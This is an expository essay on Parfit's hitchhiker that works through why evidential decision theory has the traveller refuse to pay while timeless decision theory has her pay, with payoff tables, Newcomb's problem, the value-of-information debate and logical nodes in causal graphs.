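# Evidential and timeless decision theory on Parfit's hitchhiker: why one refuses to pay and the other pays

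## The hitchhiker case and the ideas needed to follow it

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose among her options. A traveller is dying of thirst in a desert when a driver stops. He is selfish and will take her to town only if he gains by it, so he asks whether she will give him money from a cash machine when they arrive. She has nothing to give him now, and nobody will be able to make her pay later. But the driver is extremely good at reading faces, and he will leave without her if her "yes" looks like a lie.

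The traveller is selfish too, which makes the question hard to answer. Once she is safe in town, the driver has nothing more to offer her, so paying him would be a loss. If she foresees that she will reason this way at the cash machine, she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her to die. A traveller who would pay gets her ride, but at the cash machine she gives away money for a rescue that has already happened.

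Decision theorists disagree about whether the traveller should pay, and they use the case to test their theories. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. According to timeless decision theory (TDT), she should choose as though she were setting the output of the computation she carries out, wherever anyone carries it out or predicts it. The usual view is that a traveller who follows EDT refuses to pay and so dies in the desert, while one who follows TDT pays and lives. According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rival of EDT, an agent should choose the act that causes the best results in expectation. CDT also leads to refusal, by a shorter argument.

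### Parfit's version and the later ones

The case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version, the traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and she stops the only other driver there. She promises him a great reward for taking her home, but she cannot pay until they arrive. She is also "transparent", meaning that she cannot lie convincingly because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. And she knows that she is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what she believes will be worse for her. So she knows that she would break her promise, the driver can tell, and she spends the night in the desert. Parfit was examining the theory that each person's supremely rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible. He used the case to show that a purely self-interested disposition can make a person worse off, even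 if she never makes a mistake in pursuing her interests.

Parfit also considered whether the traveller could save herself by deciding, while still in the desert, to keep her promise. He answered that she could not, because she knows that paying will be worse for her when the time comes and that she never does what is worse for her. She therefore knows she will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

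Most later writers use the version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised TDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) raised the stakes from an uncomfortable night to death by thirst, made both parties perfectly selfish, and moved the special ability from the traveller to the driver. The driver becomes Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, and the price is 100 dollars from a cash machine. Yudkowsky presented the traveller's death as the standard result of CDT and as a reason to want a different theory.

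However, the driver must be able to predict what the traveller will do, not just detect whether she is lying. Her face can show what she believes she will do, but she may be wrong. A traveller who sincerely meant to pay, then changed her mind at the cash machine, would pass a lie detector test. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online reference work, the driver therefore also asks whether she has really thought through what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in the city. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* states the underlying assumption that the traveller already knows whether she will pay while she is talking to the driver, because she has a model of how she will decide in town. The driver can then read her prediction about herself from her face.

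### The payoffs and the order of events

The figures from here on follow *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out a successor to TDT called functional decision theory (FDT). In that paper, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and asks for 1,000 dollars, and dying is as bad for the traveller as losing 1,000,000 dollars. For convenience, this report values death at 0 and rescue at 1,000,000, which doesn't change any comparison between options. Here, 99% accuracy means that the driver correctly predicts whether the traveller would pay 99 times in 100, whichever way the traveller is disposed, so he rescues 99% of those who would pay and mistakenly rescues 1% of those who would not.

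| | Driver rescues her | Driver leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay in town | 999,000 (chance 99%) | 0 (chance 1%) |
| She would refuse in town | 1,000,000 (chance 1%) | 0 (chance 99%) |

Putting a life and a cash payment on one scale is an idealisation. The numbers stand for utility, a measure of how much the traveller wants each outcome, and the dollar signs in the literature are only a convenience. The exact ratio matters little. The driver also doesn't have to be nearly infallible. According to Arbital, a fairly good reader of faces would be enough if the traveller cares about significant shifts in her chance of survival. With these payoffs, travellers who would pay do better on average than those who would refuse as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

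The traveller's selfishness matters more. Most people would pay the driver out of gratitude or because they had promised to. If the guilt of breaking her word were worse for the traveller than losing 1,000 units, she would prefer to pay, and every theory discussed here would recommend it. The case therefore stipulates that she has no such motives. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these motives still influence people's judgments about the case, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. A reader who finds it obvious that the traveller should pay has reason to ask whether it would seem as obvious if the driver were a machine.

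The driver first stops and asks his question. The traveller does not yet know whether he will take her, although she can work out what she would do in town. The driver then reads her face, forecasts whether she would pay, and either takes her or drives away. If he takes her, she sees when they arrive that she is in town, and can infer that he forecast payment. She chooses whether to pay only after this, and neither choice will put her back in the desert.

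In the desert, the traveller thus asks "will I pay?" and answers with a prediction about her own conduct, while in town she asks "shall I pay?" and answers with a decision. The desert self is the traveller before the rescue, and the town self is the same traveller when payment is due. The desert self badly wants the payment to be made but can't make it, because that is up to the town self, who has already received everything the payment was supposed to buy. In the Alignment Forum's description, the agent has to give something up later to get something earlier.

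The traveller in town has a real choice because the driver is fallible. If the driver never made mistakes, anyone who reached town would be certain to pay, and it would be odd to ask what a traveller there should do. With an error rate of 1%, a few people who refuse to pay still reach town and keep their 1,000.

### Probability and expected utility

All the theories at issue tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that option:

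EU(A) = P(O₁ if A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ if A) × U(O₂) + …

Here A is the option, the Os are its possible outcomes, P stands for probability and U for utility.

The words "if A" matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. She overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, gives numbers for a similar case. The student has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8 if she studies, compared with 5 and −2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

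What "the probability of O if A" should mean is the point on which the theories part. The simplest reading is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another:

P(O | A) = P(O and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

EDT uses conditional probability, which measures how strongly one fact is evidence for another. A fact can be evidence for another without causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin of unknown bias lands heads. That is some evidence that the next toss will also be heads, but the first toss doesn't cause the second result. CDT replaces the conditional probability with a measure of what the act would cause. The two measures agree for the student, because studying is evidence of passing by helping to cause it.

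Updating means replacing the old probability of each claim with its probability conditional on what one has observed. Suppose that 200 travellers meet the driver, and that 100 of them would pay and 100 would refuse. He takes 99 of those who would pay and 1 of those who would refuse, so 100 people reach town and 99 of them will pay. An onlooker who picks one of the 200 at random should start out 50% confident that she would pay and 50% confident that she will be rescued. If he then sees her in town, he should become 99% confident that she would pay and 100% confident that she was rescued. The traveller can update too. Once she sees the town, she gives her rescue a probability of 1, or very nearly 1, however much she doubted it in the desert.

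Lastly, an act is one thing done in one situation, such as handing over 1,000 at the cash machine, while a policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation that might arise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, and the entry that matters here is what the traveller does on seeing that she is in town. A traveller whom the driver leaves behind never refuses to pay, but she may well have had the policy of refusing, and the driver responds to the policy. Before the driver makes his forecast, the policy of paying has an expected utility of 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010, and the policy of refusing has 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Once the traveller has been rescued and is in town, the act of paying leaves her with 999,000 and the act of refusing leaves her with 1,000,000. Both comparisons are correct, but the theories differ on which should guide her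 at the cash machine.

### Newcomb's problem and the causal refusal

The hitchhiker case is one of a family of puzzles descended from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) brought into philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box whose contents she can't see. She may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. If he forecast that she would take only the opaque box, he put 1,000,000 dollars in it. Otherwise, he left it empty.

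Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. Taking only that box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while taking both has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes one box. An agent who follows CDT reasons that her choice cannot change what the predictor did earlier, so she assigns the same probability *p* to the opaque box being full whichever option she considers. One box is worth 1,000,000 × *p* to her, and two boxes are worth exactly 1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both.

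Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the two-boxers' reply as a story about a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would signal her to take both boxes whether the opaque one was full or empty, so she may as well take both without waiting for the signal. Philosophers still disagree about which side is right. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of the philosophers who answered favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two.

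CDT applies to the hitchhiker case in the same way. In town, the traveller asks what paying would cause. She would lose 1,000, and the driver's forecast and the ride would be unaffected because both are in the past. Refusing leaves her with 1,000,000 and paying with 999,000, so she refuses. She would refuse even if she were not yet certain of being saved. Suppose she had to send her bank an instruction after the driver had decided but before she knew his decision, and the instruction would take effect only if she reached town. If *p* is her probability of rescue, an instruction to pay is worth 999,000 × *p* and an instruction to refuse is worth 1,000,000 × *p*. Refusing is still worth more, because by then her choice can no longer cause the rescue.

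Before the driver looked at her face, the same traveller would gladly have signed an enforceable contract to pay, because signing would have caused him to expect payment and raised her chance of rescue from 1% to 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares note that agents who follow CDT or EDT would do better if they could bind themselves in this way, but the case allows no such contract. So in the desert, a traveller who follows CDT wishes she were going to pay, foresees that she will not, and cannot hide this from the driver.

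An important difference from Newcomb's problem is that the hitchhiker sees the result of the forecast before she chooses. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which uses the same payoffs, therefore models the case so that the driver's forecast can influence whether the traveller pays. A closer comparison is the variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor fills the second box only if he forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will take just that one. An agent who sees 1,001,000 in the boxes then has to decide whether to leave 1,000 behind, much as the hitchhiker has to decide whether to pay once she is at the cash machine in town.

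Seeing the result does not change CDT's answer, but people usually cite it to explain EDT's. The standard verdict is that an agent who follows EDT refuses to pay the driver, even though she takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem. According to Arbital, she can already see that she is in the city, so paying brings her no further good news about being there. The standard verdict on TDT is that the traveller pays. Yudkowsky listed the hitchhiker in 2009 among the problems that his theory handles without promises or contracts, and Arbital adds that a traveller who follows TDT will pay even if she fully accounts for having arrived.

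## How evidential decision theory reaches its refusal

The standard verdict is that a traveller who follows EDT refuses to pay at the cash machine because paying would bring her no good news. Checking this requires a measure of news, which Richard Jeffrey supplied in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, Jeffrey treated acts, states of the world and outcomes all as propositions, to which an agent can attach both a probability and a utility. The traveller can therefore have a degree of belief in "I will pay", just as she can in "it will rain", and can consider how glad she would be to learn that it was true. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory*, a defence of the theory, calls this the proposition's news value.

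The news value V of an act A is its expected utility, with each "probability if A" read as a conditional probability:

V(A) = P(O₁ | A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × U(O₂) + …

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, derives this formula from an assumption of Jeffrey's about desire. If we divide the ways A could be true into separate cases, how much an agent wants A is the average of how much she wants A together with each case, weighted by the probability of that case given A. The cases need not be independent of the act, so the outcomes themselves can serve as the cases, and the formula follows. An act's expected utility under EDT is therefore how much the agent wants it to be true. A defender of CDT must accept that a rational agent sometimes passes over an act she would find more desirable than the one she chooses.

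The agent has usually observed something before she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore condition every probability in their version of the formula on the observation x as well as on the act, so that P(O | A) becomes P(O | A, x). The traveller's choice under EDT depends on what x is.

### At the cash machine

In town, x is "I am in town". Given that, the probability that the driver took her is 1 if she pays and 1 if she refuses:

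V(pay | in town) = 1 × 999,000 = 999,000

V(refuse | in town) = 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

She refuses. The driver's accuracy doesn't appear in either line because it would matter only if her choice were evidence about his forecast. She can see that she is in town, so she already knows what he forecast, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Decision theorists say that being in town screens off her choice from the forecast.

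Of the 200 travellers, 99 payers and 1 refuser reach town. The payers end up with 999,000 each and the refuser with 1,000,000. The other 99 refusers died in the desert, but the traveller at the cash machine leaves them out of the comparison because she knows she isn't one of them. If the driver were right only 60% of the time, 60 payers and 40 refusers would reach town, and they would end up with the same amounts. His accuracy affects how surprised she should be to find herself refusing. But the formula evaluates each act on the assumption that she performs it, so the improbability of refusing doesn't lower its value.

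CDT gives the same two figures. Arntzenius (2008) notes in *No Regrets* that followers of EDT and CDT similarly choose alike in Newcomb's problem once they have seen what is in the boxes.

### Before she knows the outcome

Now return to the instruction that the traveller sends her bank before she knows what the driver has decided. Call it a payment order, which she can sign or refuse and which takes effect only in town. The driver's forecast, again 99% accurate, was about what she would do with this order. She has no observation that settles the matter, so her choice is strong evidence about his decision:

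V(sign) = 0.99 × 999,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 989,010

V(refuse) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000

She signs, whereas a traveller who follows CDT would refuse. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider a fact K that an act A cannot influence, such as the driver's decision. An agent uses P(K) under CDT and P(K | A) under EDT.

She signs the order but refuses to pay at the cash machine because by then she knows what the driver decided. His decision has already been made in both situations, so the order of events can't explain the difference. Knowledge of a future event would have the same effect. If a completely trustworthy informant told her, before the driver had stopped, that she was going to reach town, she would refuse to sign.

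However, she should refuse under EDT only if she is almost certain that she is in town. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the travellers whom the driver leaves behind hallucinates the town and its cash machine, and that he forecasts what she would do if she seemed to see them. Out of 100,000 refusers, 1,000 reach town and 99 others only think they have. Out of 100,000 payers, 99,000 reach town and 1 other only thinks so. If a traveller seems to be standing at a cash machine, the chance that she is really there is 91% if she refuses and about 99.999% if she pays. Refusing is worth about 910,000 and paying about 999,000, so under EDT she should pay. With these payoffs, paying becomes the better choice once the hallucination rate exceeds about 1 in 100,000. Someone who has nearly died of thirst might well have that much doubt about what she sees. The refusal that people attribute to EDT therefore depends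 on stipulating that she has no doubt.

### Back in the desert

When the driver asks his question, the traveller can already do the calculation she would do at the cash machine. She knows that she follows EDT and knows what she will see if she arrives, so she predicts that she will refuse to pay. Her "yes" would be a lie, and 99 times in 100 the driver sees this and leaves her.

In the desert, the hitchhiker regrets that she will refuse to pay, since the news that she will pay is worth 989,010 to her and the news that she will refuse is worth only 10,000. But she can't make that choice until she is in town. To compare the two acts, she has to leave some small chance that she will pay, because the formula is undefined for an act whose probability is zero. Her utilities and her decision theory will be the same in town as they are now, but what she learns on the way will reverse her ranking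 of the two acts.

She would therefore bind herself if she could. A contract that forced her to pay would raise her expected payoff from 10,000 to 989,010, so she would accept a loss of up to 979,010 to get it. She would have the same reason to accept a drug or hypnosis that could turn her into someone who pays her debts. A traveller who follows CDT also wants to be bound, but the two theories differ on how late binding herself is still worthwhile. The table assumes that the driver can forecast whether she will bind herself as reliably as he forecasts payment.

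| When the chance to bind herself arises | Under CDT | Under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the driver reads her face | She binds herself | She binds herself |
| After he has decided, before she knows his decision | She does not | She binds herself |
| After she knows that he is taking her to town | She does not | She does not |

Under CDT, it is worthwhile for the traveller to bind herself to pay only while this can still influence the driver, whereas under EDT it is worthwhile for as long as it would be good news about whether he will take her. Under EDT, it therefore stops being worthwhile when she learns that he is taking her, which may be well before she sees the town. Suppose that when the driver questions her, a traveller honestly expects to pay, but she converts to EDT during the drive. She will refuse at the cash machine and, if she never expects to need such a rescue again, will have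 no wish to make herself pay. *Can you control the past?*, an essay more favourable to EDT than many philosophers are, suggests that attractive versions of the theory may need agents to follow the policy they would have committed to before learning what they now know, which Jeffrey's formula does not require.

### Paying not to look

A traveller who can't commit herself to paying may still be able to avoid learning where she is. Suppose the driver has already made his decision and the traveller is wearing a blindfold. She can keep it on, for a fee, until she has signed or refused the payment order, or she can take it off for free and decide once she knows where she is. The driver predicted whether she would end up paying, again with 99% accuracy.

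If she takes the blindfold off, she will find herself either in the desert, with nothing to decide, or in town, where she will refuse to pay. She knows this beforehand, so taking it off would be evidence that the driver predicted she would refuse and left her in the desert. Taking it off therefore has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. If she keeps it on, she will sign, which has an expected value of 989,010 before the fee. So she would pay up to 989,010 − 10,000 = 979,010 to avoid seeing where she is, even though she owes the fee wherever she is.

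Writers have found the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a version called Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent who follows EDT would pay up to 799,000 dollars not to look. In a similar exercise in Schwarz's chapter, a demon threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays £100,000. With the chapter's assumed accuracy of 95%, the agent would pay up to £899,000.

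Many people see this as a serious objection to EDT, because it conflicts with a well-known theorem about the value of information. According to the theorem, an agent should never expect to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, although Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing the agent to a government that can choose either the best single tax regime for the whole country or the best one for each of its fifty states. Choosing state by state can't produce a lower total, since the government could always choose the same regime for every state. Likewise, an agent who will learn which possibility is true can choose the best act for each, and at worst she chooses what she would have chosen anyway.

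The proof assumes that each possibility has the same probability whatever the agent does. This holds under CDT. The traveller will refuse to pay with or without the blindfold, so if *p* is her probability that the driver took her, her prospects are 1,000,000 × *p* either way, and she would pay nothing to avoid looking. Under EDT, the probabilities change with the act. The traveller assigns a probability of 0.99 to being in the town when she considers signing under the blindfold, but only 0.01 when she considers looking, because an agent who looks will refuse. The government's argument would fail in the same way if choosing taxes state by state were a sign that most of the population had left.

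In pressing this objection, Yudkowsky and Soares treat information as a tool that an agent can disregard if she expects it to mislead her. They therefore find it alarming that an agent who follows EDT can expect to end up worse off by learning more about her surroundings. In this case, the traveller's observation would be accurate and she would draw the correct conclusion from it, so it would not mislead her.

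An evidentialist can reply that the hitchhiker is trying to control what she later does in town, not to avoid bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT themselves, make this point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent pays a dollar not to learn what is in the box. She would rather keep the dollar and commit her later self to taking one box, but she can't, and ignorance is the next best option. Likewise, if the hitchhiker could bind herself to pay, she could take off the blindfold and still expect 989,010, so she pays the fee only because she can't bind herself.

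Isaacs and Levinstein think a different case shows that EDT is at fault. Captors flip a coin and will torture their prisoner if it lands tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds, and they erase his memory in between. The light is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay a dollar to make any later light red regardless of the coin, and he is certain that he always decides the same way. If he is someone who pays, the red light he sees now may be one he rigged earlier, which makes it weaker evidence of torture and puts his probability of torture below 90%. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although the dollar can't affect the coin and he has no later decision to protect. This argument depends on disputed rules for reasoning when one doesn't know which round it is, but it helps to show what is different about the hitchhiker's blindfold, which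 she would buy because of what she would otherwise do in town.

Ahmed and Salow question Good's theorem itself. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions. An observer can make out the position only to within one on either side. For 60 cents, she can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. If the hand points to 53, she can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so she buys the "even" ticket and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand points, so she would do better not to look. This description is open to dispute, since it implies that she can have evidence without knowing exactly what her evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that if the theorem depends on such a disputed question, it can't be the platitude that people take it for.

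They propose that an agent should instead make her act depend on the answer to a question, and should look first only when looking is a way of doing this. The payment order takes effect only if the traveller reaches town, so it already depends on the right question, and looking would add nothing useful. *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* shows that CDT, too, can recommend against a free observation when an agent cannot control her later choices. These replies explain why the traveller would buy the blindfold, but someone who would pay with her eyes open gets 989,010 without any fee. This difference does not settle whether the refusal is a mistake.

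The two-boxers' story about a well-informed friend also applies to the payment order. If the driver took the traveller, the friend will tell her not to sign. If he left her, the order will never take effect and the friend will have no preference. So the friend never recommends signing, but under EDT the traveller signs. *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a commentary on an earlier book by Ahmed, discusses his answer that better-informed advice can be bad to follow in ignorance. A soldier who can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle should obviously buy the armour. But suppose a time-traveller tells him whether he will survive. Ahmed argues that armour is then a waste of money if he is going to die and unnecessary if he is going to live.

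The commentary does not accept Ahmed's reading of the example. A soldier who learns that he will die and then decides against armour should expect to die from a blow that armour might have stopped, so he has good reason to reconsider. People who already favour EDT will probably accept Ahmed's reading, and others will not, so the example does little to settle the matter.

### An agent who knows her own motives

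Some evidentialists deny that a clear-headed agent would sign the payment order. Their argument, called the tickle defence, is easiest to see in a medical example from Schwarz's chapter. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility, and cancer subtracts 10. If her probability of cancer is 80% given that she smokes and 20% given that she doesn't, smoking has a news value of −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT seems to require her to give up a harmless pleasure. But suppose the gene works by producing a craving, or "tickle", which she can feel. Once she notices the craving, she already has the evidence about her genes that smoking would have given her. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether she smokes or not, so the news value of smoking is higher by 1.

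Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes how Ellery Eells and Jeffrey extended this idea to agents who feel no particular craving. Eells argued that a hidden cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, she has a "metatickle", a piece of self-knowledge T that screens off her act from the state S that she cares about:

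P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes both boxes, because her choice gives her no evidence about the prediction beyond what she could already work out from her own mind.

The tickle defence makes no difference at the cash machine, where seeing the town already screens off the traveller's rescue from her choice. It does matter for the payment order. If her self-knowledge fixes her probability of rescue whichever way she chooses, she refuses, for the same reason as a traveller who follows CDT. She also has no reason to pay for the blindfold, since she would refuse with it on or off, and she would not bind herself once the driver had made his decision. The defence therefore eliminates the fee of 979,010, but it does not get her out of the desert, because she still expects to refuse and the driver can still see that she expects to.

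The defence looks more plausible here than in many versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor who scans brains might detect something the agent could never find by introspection, but in the usual hitchhiker case the driver reads the traveller's expectation about whether she will pay, and she knows what she expects. Even so, she would have to know herself extremely well. If her chance of rescue is 50% given that she refuses, signing is still the better choice under EDT if it raises that chance to just over 50.05%. A twitch that the driver noticed and she did not could easily make that much difference.

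Skyrms raised a more general difficulty, which Huttegger presents for Newcomb's problem but which also applies to the payment order. An agent gains the relevant self-knowledge only by deliberating. While the traveller is undecided, her choice carries a good deal of evidence, so signing looks much better and she grows more confident that she will sign. As she does, she learns more about herself, and signing carries less evidence. Her deliberation stops when the two options become equally attractive, though she is still not certain to sign. She never reaches the firm refusal that the defence was supposed to produce. Huttegger replies that deliberation can follow other plausible courses that bring EDT and CDT into agreement. He accepts that deliberation won't always lead to agreement, but argues that the theories conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her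 choices.

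## How timeless decision theory represents the choice

Under EDT and CDT, the traveller starts from an act, handing over 1,000 at the cash machine, and asks how it relates to the driver's forecast. Under TDT, she starts from the reasoning that will produce the act. That reasoning has a definite result, whether or not she has reached it yet, and the driver was trying to work out the same result when he looked at her face. To represent this link, Yudkowsky added a new kind of variable to causal diagrams.

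### Two calculators and one product

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, explained the variable with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. In the example, an engineer knows the exact physical state of both machines but has not worked out the product. When she hears that the display on Mars reads 56,088, she can conclude, before any signal could have travelled between the planets, that the one on Venus reads 56,088 too.

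Her inference conflicts with a basic rule for causal graphs, whose modern theory was largely developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph consists of variables, or nodes, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Yudkowsky's longer paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses a slippery pavement as an example. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. If two variables are correlated and neither influences the other, they should share a cause. Knowing the state of every common cause should then screen off one variable from the other, for anyone who hasn't observed something that both influence.

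The engineer knows every physical cause that the calculators share, but one display is still evidence about the other because she doesn't know the answer to the calculation they both perform. The case is different for two sealed envelopes with the same number inside. Opening the one on Mars would usually reveal the number in the one on Venus, but someone who had watched the number go into both, and so knew their shared cause, would learn nothing new.

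Ignoring this would cost her money. In a second version of the example, the calculators are in Mongolia and on Neptune, the sum is 678 × 987, and a trustworthy source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. If she thinks each answer is 50% likely and treats the displays as independent, she must assign a 25% probability to Mongolia showing 669,186 and Neptune showing 669,168. She would then pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if that happens, even though two working calculators can't disagree.

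Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a logical node, a variable that stands for the unknown output of a known computation, with arrows running from it to both displays. The engineer can't observe the node itself, but she can infer its value from anything that depends on it, including her own pocket calculator. If two of three calculators showed 56,088 and the third showed 56,086, she would probably trust the two that agreed and suspect a fault in the third. Yudkowsky claims that uncertainty about arithmetic obeys the same rules as uncertainty about an unseen cause, so a graph meant to give correct probabilities must represent it. He does not claim that the product is a physical object acting on the machines.

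### The decision formula

Under TDT, an agent regards her own decision as the output of a computation and gives that output a logical node. The outline's formula tells her to choose the act A with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(this computation outputs A □→ O | the rest of what she knows)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U is utility, as before. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". The agent weights each outcome by the probability that it would occur if her computation were to output A.

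She calculates this probability using Pearl's technique of surgery. Suppose that someone pours water over the pavement. To calculate the effects, we cut the arrows from the rain and the sprinkler to "wet", set "wet" to true, and recompute whatever depends on it. The pavement is now more likely to be slippery, but the probability of rain stays the same. Someone who merely found the pavement wet should instead become more confident that it had rained.

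A traveller who follows TDT starts with what she knows about the initial state of her decision computation, such as her goals, beliefs and way of reasoning. She then sets the output to "pay" and recomputes everything that depends on it, including any other instance of the same computation and any prediction of it. This gives her an expected utility for "pay". She does the same for "refuse" and outputs whichever has the higher expected utility.

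The starting state matters because her genes or upbringing may influence both how she decides and other things she cares about. Once she knows which computation she is running, its output gives her no further evidence about her genes or upbringing. The tickle defence of EDT relies on a similar step, but it also removes the link between her choice and the driver's forecast. TDT preserves that link with an arrow from the logical node. *Timeless Decision Theory* describes the ideal as a tickle defence that would let an agent ignore a misleading gene and still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

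The formula refers to itself, since "this computation" is the one evaluating the formula. If the traveller had to discover her output by running her whole computation inside itself, she would never finish. Surgery avoids this regress because she assumes each output in turn instead of deriving it.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. An algorithm such as "multiply by 987" gives different results for different inputs, while a computation such as 678 × 987 has only one result. The traveller's logical node must therefore specify her situation as well as her way of reasoning.

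### The graph for the hitchhiker

Timeless decision theory represents the choice as a node, "what this computation outputs when in town", whose value is either "pay" or "refuse". One arrow runs from this node to the payment at the cash machine and another to the driver's forecast. The forecast influences whether he takes the traveller to town, which determines whether she is there to pay. No arrow runs from the payment back to the forecast, so the theory does not require her to believe that her payment changes the past.

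The driver is 99% accurate, so the arrow to his forecast carries that probability. In the desert, before she knows whether he will take her, the output "pay" is therefore worth 989,010 and the output "refuse" 10,000, the same values the two policies had before the forecast. By this calculation she pays, but whether she may still use it after seeing the town is a separate question.

The payment order makes the three theories easier to compare, because the hitchhiker signs or refuses it without knowing whether the driver has taken her. In the graph, the order replaces the payment, and the logical node becomes "what this computation outputs when asked to sign". As before, *p* is her probability of rescue under CDT.

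| | What she does to the graph | Chance of rescue if she signs | Chance of rescue if she refuses | Value of signing | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Sets her signature by hand | *p* | *p* | 999,000 × *p* | 1,000,000 × *p* |
| EDT | Conditions on her signature | 99% | 1% | 989,010 | 10,000 |
| TDT | Sets the output of her computation by hand | 99% | 1% | 989,010 | 10,000 |

Under CDT, she cuts the arrow into her signature, which disconnects it from the forecast. Under EDT, she cuts no arrows, so her signature is evidence that the logical node has the value "sign" and therefore that the driver forecast a signature. Under TDT, she intervenes on the logical node, and both the signature and the forecast change to match.

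EDT and TDT agree about the order because the driver's forecast is the source of the correlation. Suppose instead that he makes no forecast and picks people up because he likes freckles. A gene causes both freckles and a habit of paying one's debts, so he still takes 99% of those who would sign and 1% of those who would refuse. The traveller does not know whether she has freckles. Under EDT, unless the tickle defence applies, she gets the same figures as before and signs. Under TDT, the causal graph has no arrow from her computation to her freckles. Her chance of rescue is the same for both outputs, so she refuses and saves 1,000 if she lives. By the same reasoning, a follower of TDT smokes in the medical example where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Under TDT, the traveller therefore needs to know how the driver achieves his 99% record as well as the record itself.

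### Why change the computation and not the act?

Yudkowsky's chief argument against CDT's surgery is that it makes an agent imagine things she can see are impossible. His example is Andy, a mind that runs on a computer and faces Newcomb's problem. The experimenters copy Andy, run the copy in identical surroundings, and put the million in the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Then the original Andy chooses. If he follows CDT, he holds the copy's choice fixed while he considers different choices of his own, so he imagines one computation with two different results, as though 678 × 987 could be 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

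A defender of CDT can object that an agent who follows TDT also imagines impossible things. Her computation has only one output, so every other output she considers is impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this, but points out that she doesn't know which outputs are impossible until she has decided. Similarly, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Andy, by contrast, knows while deliberating that he and his copy can't differ.

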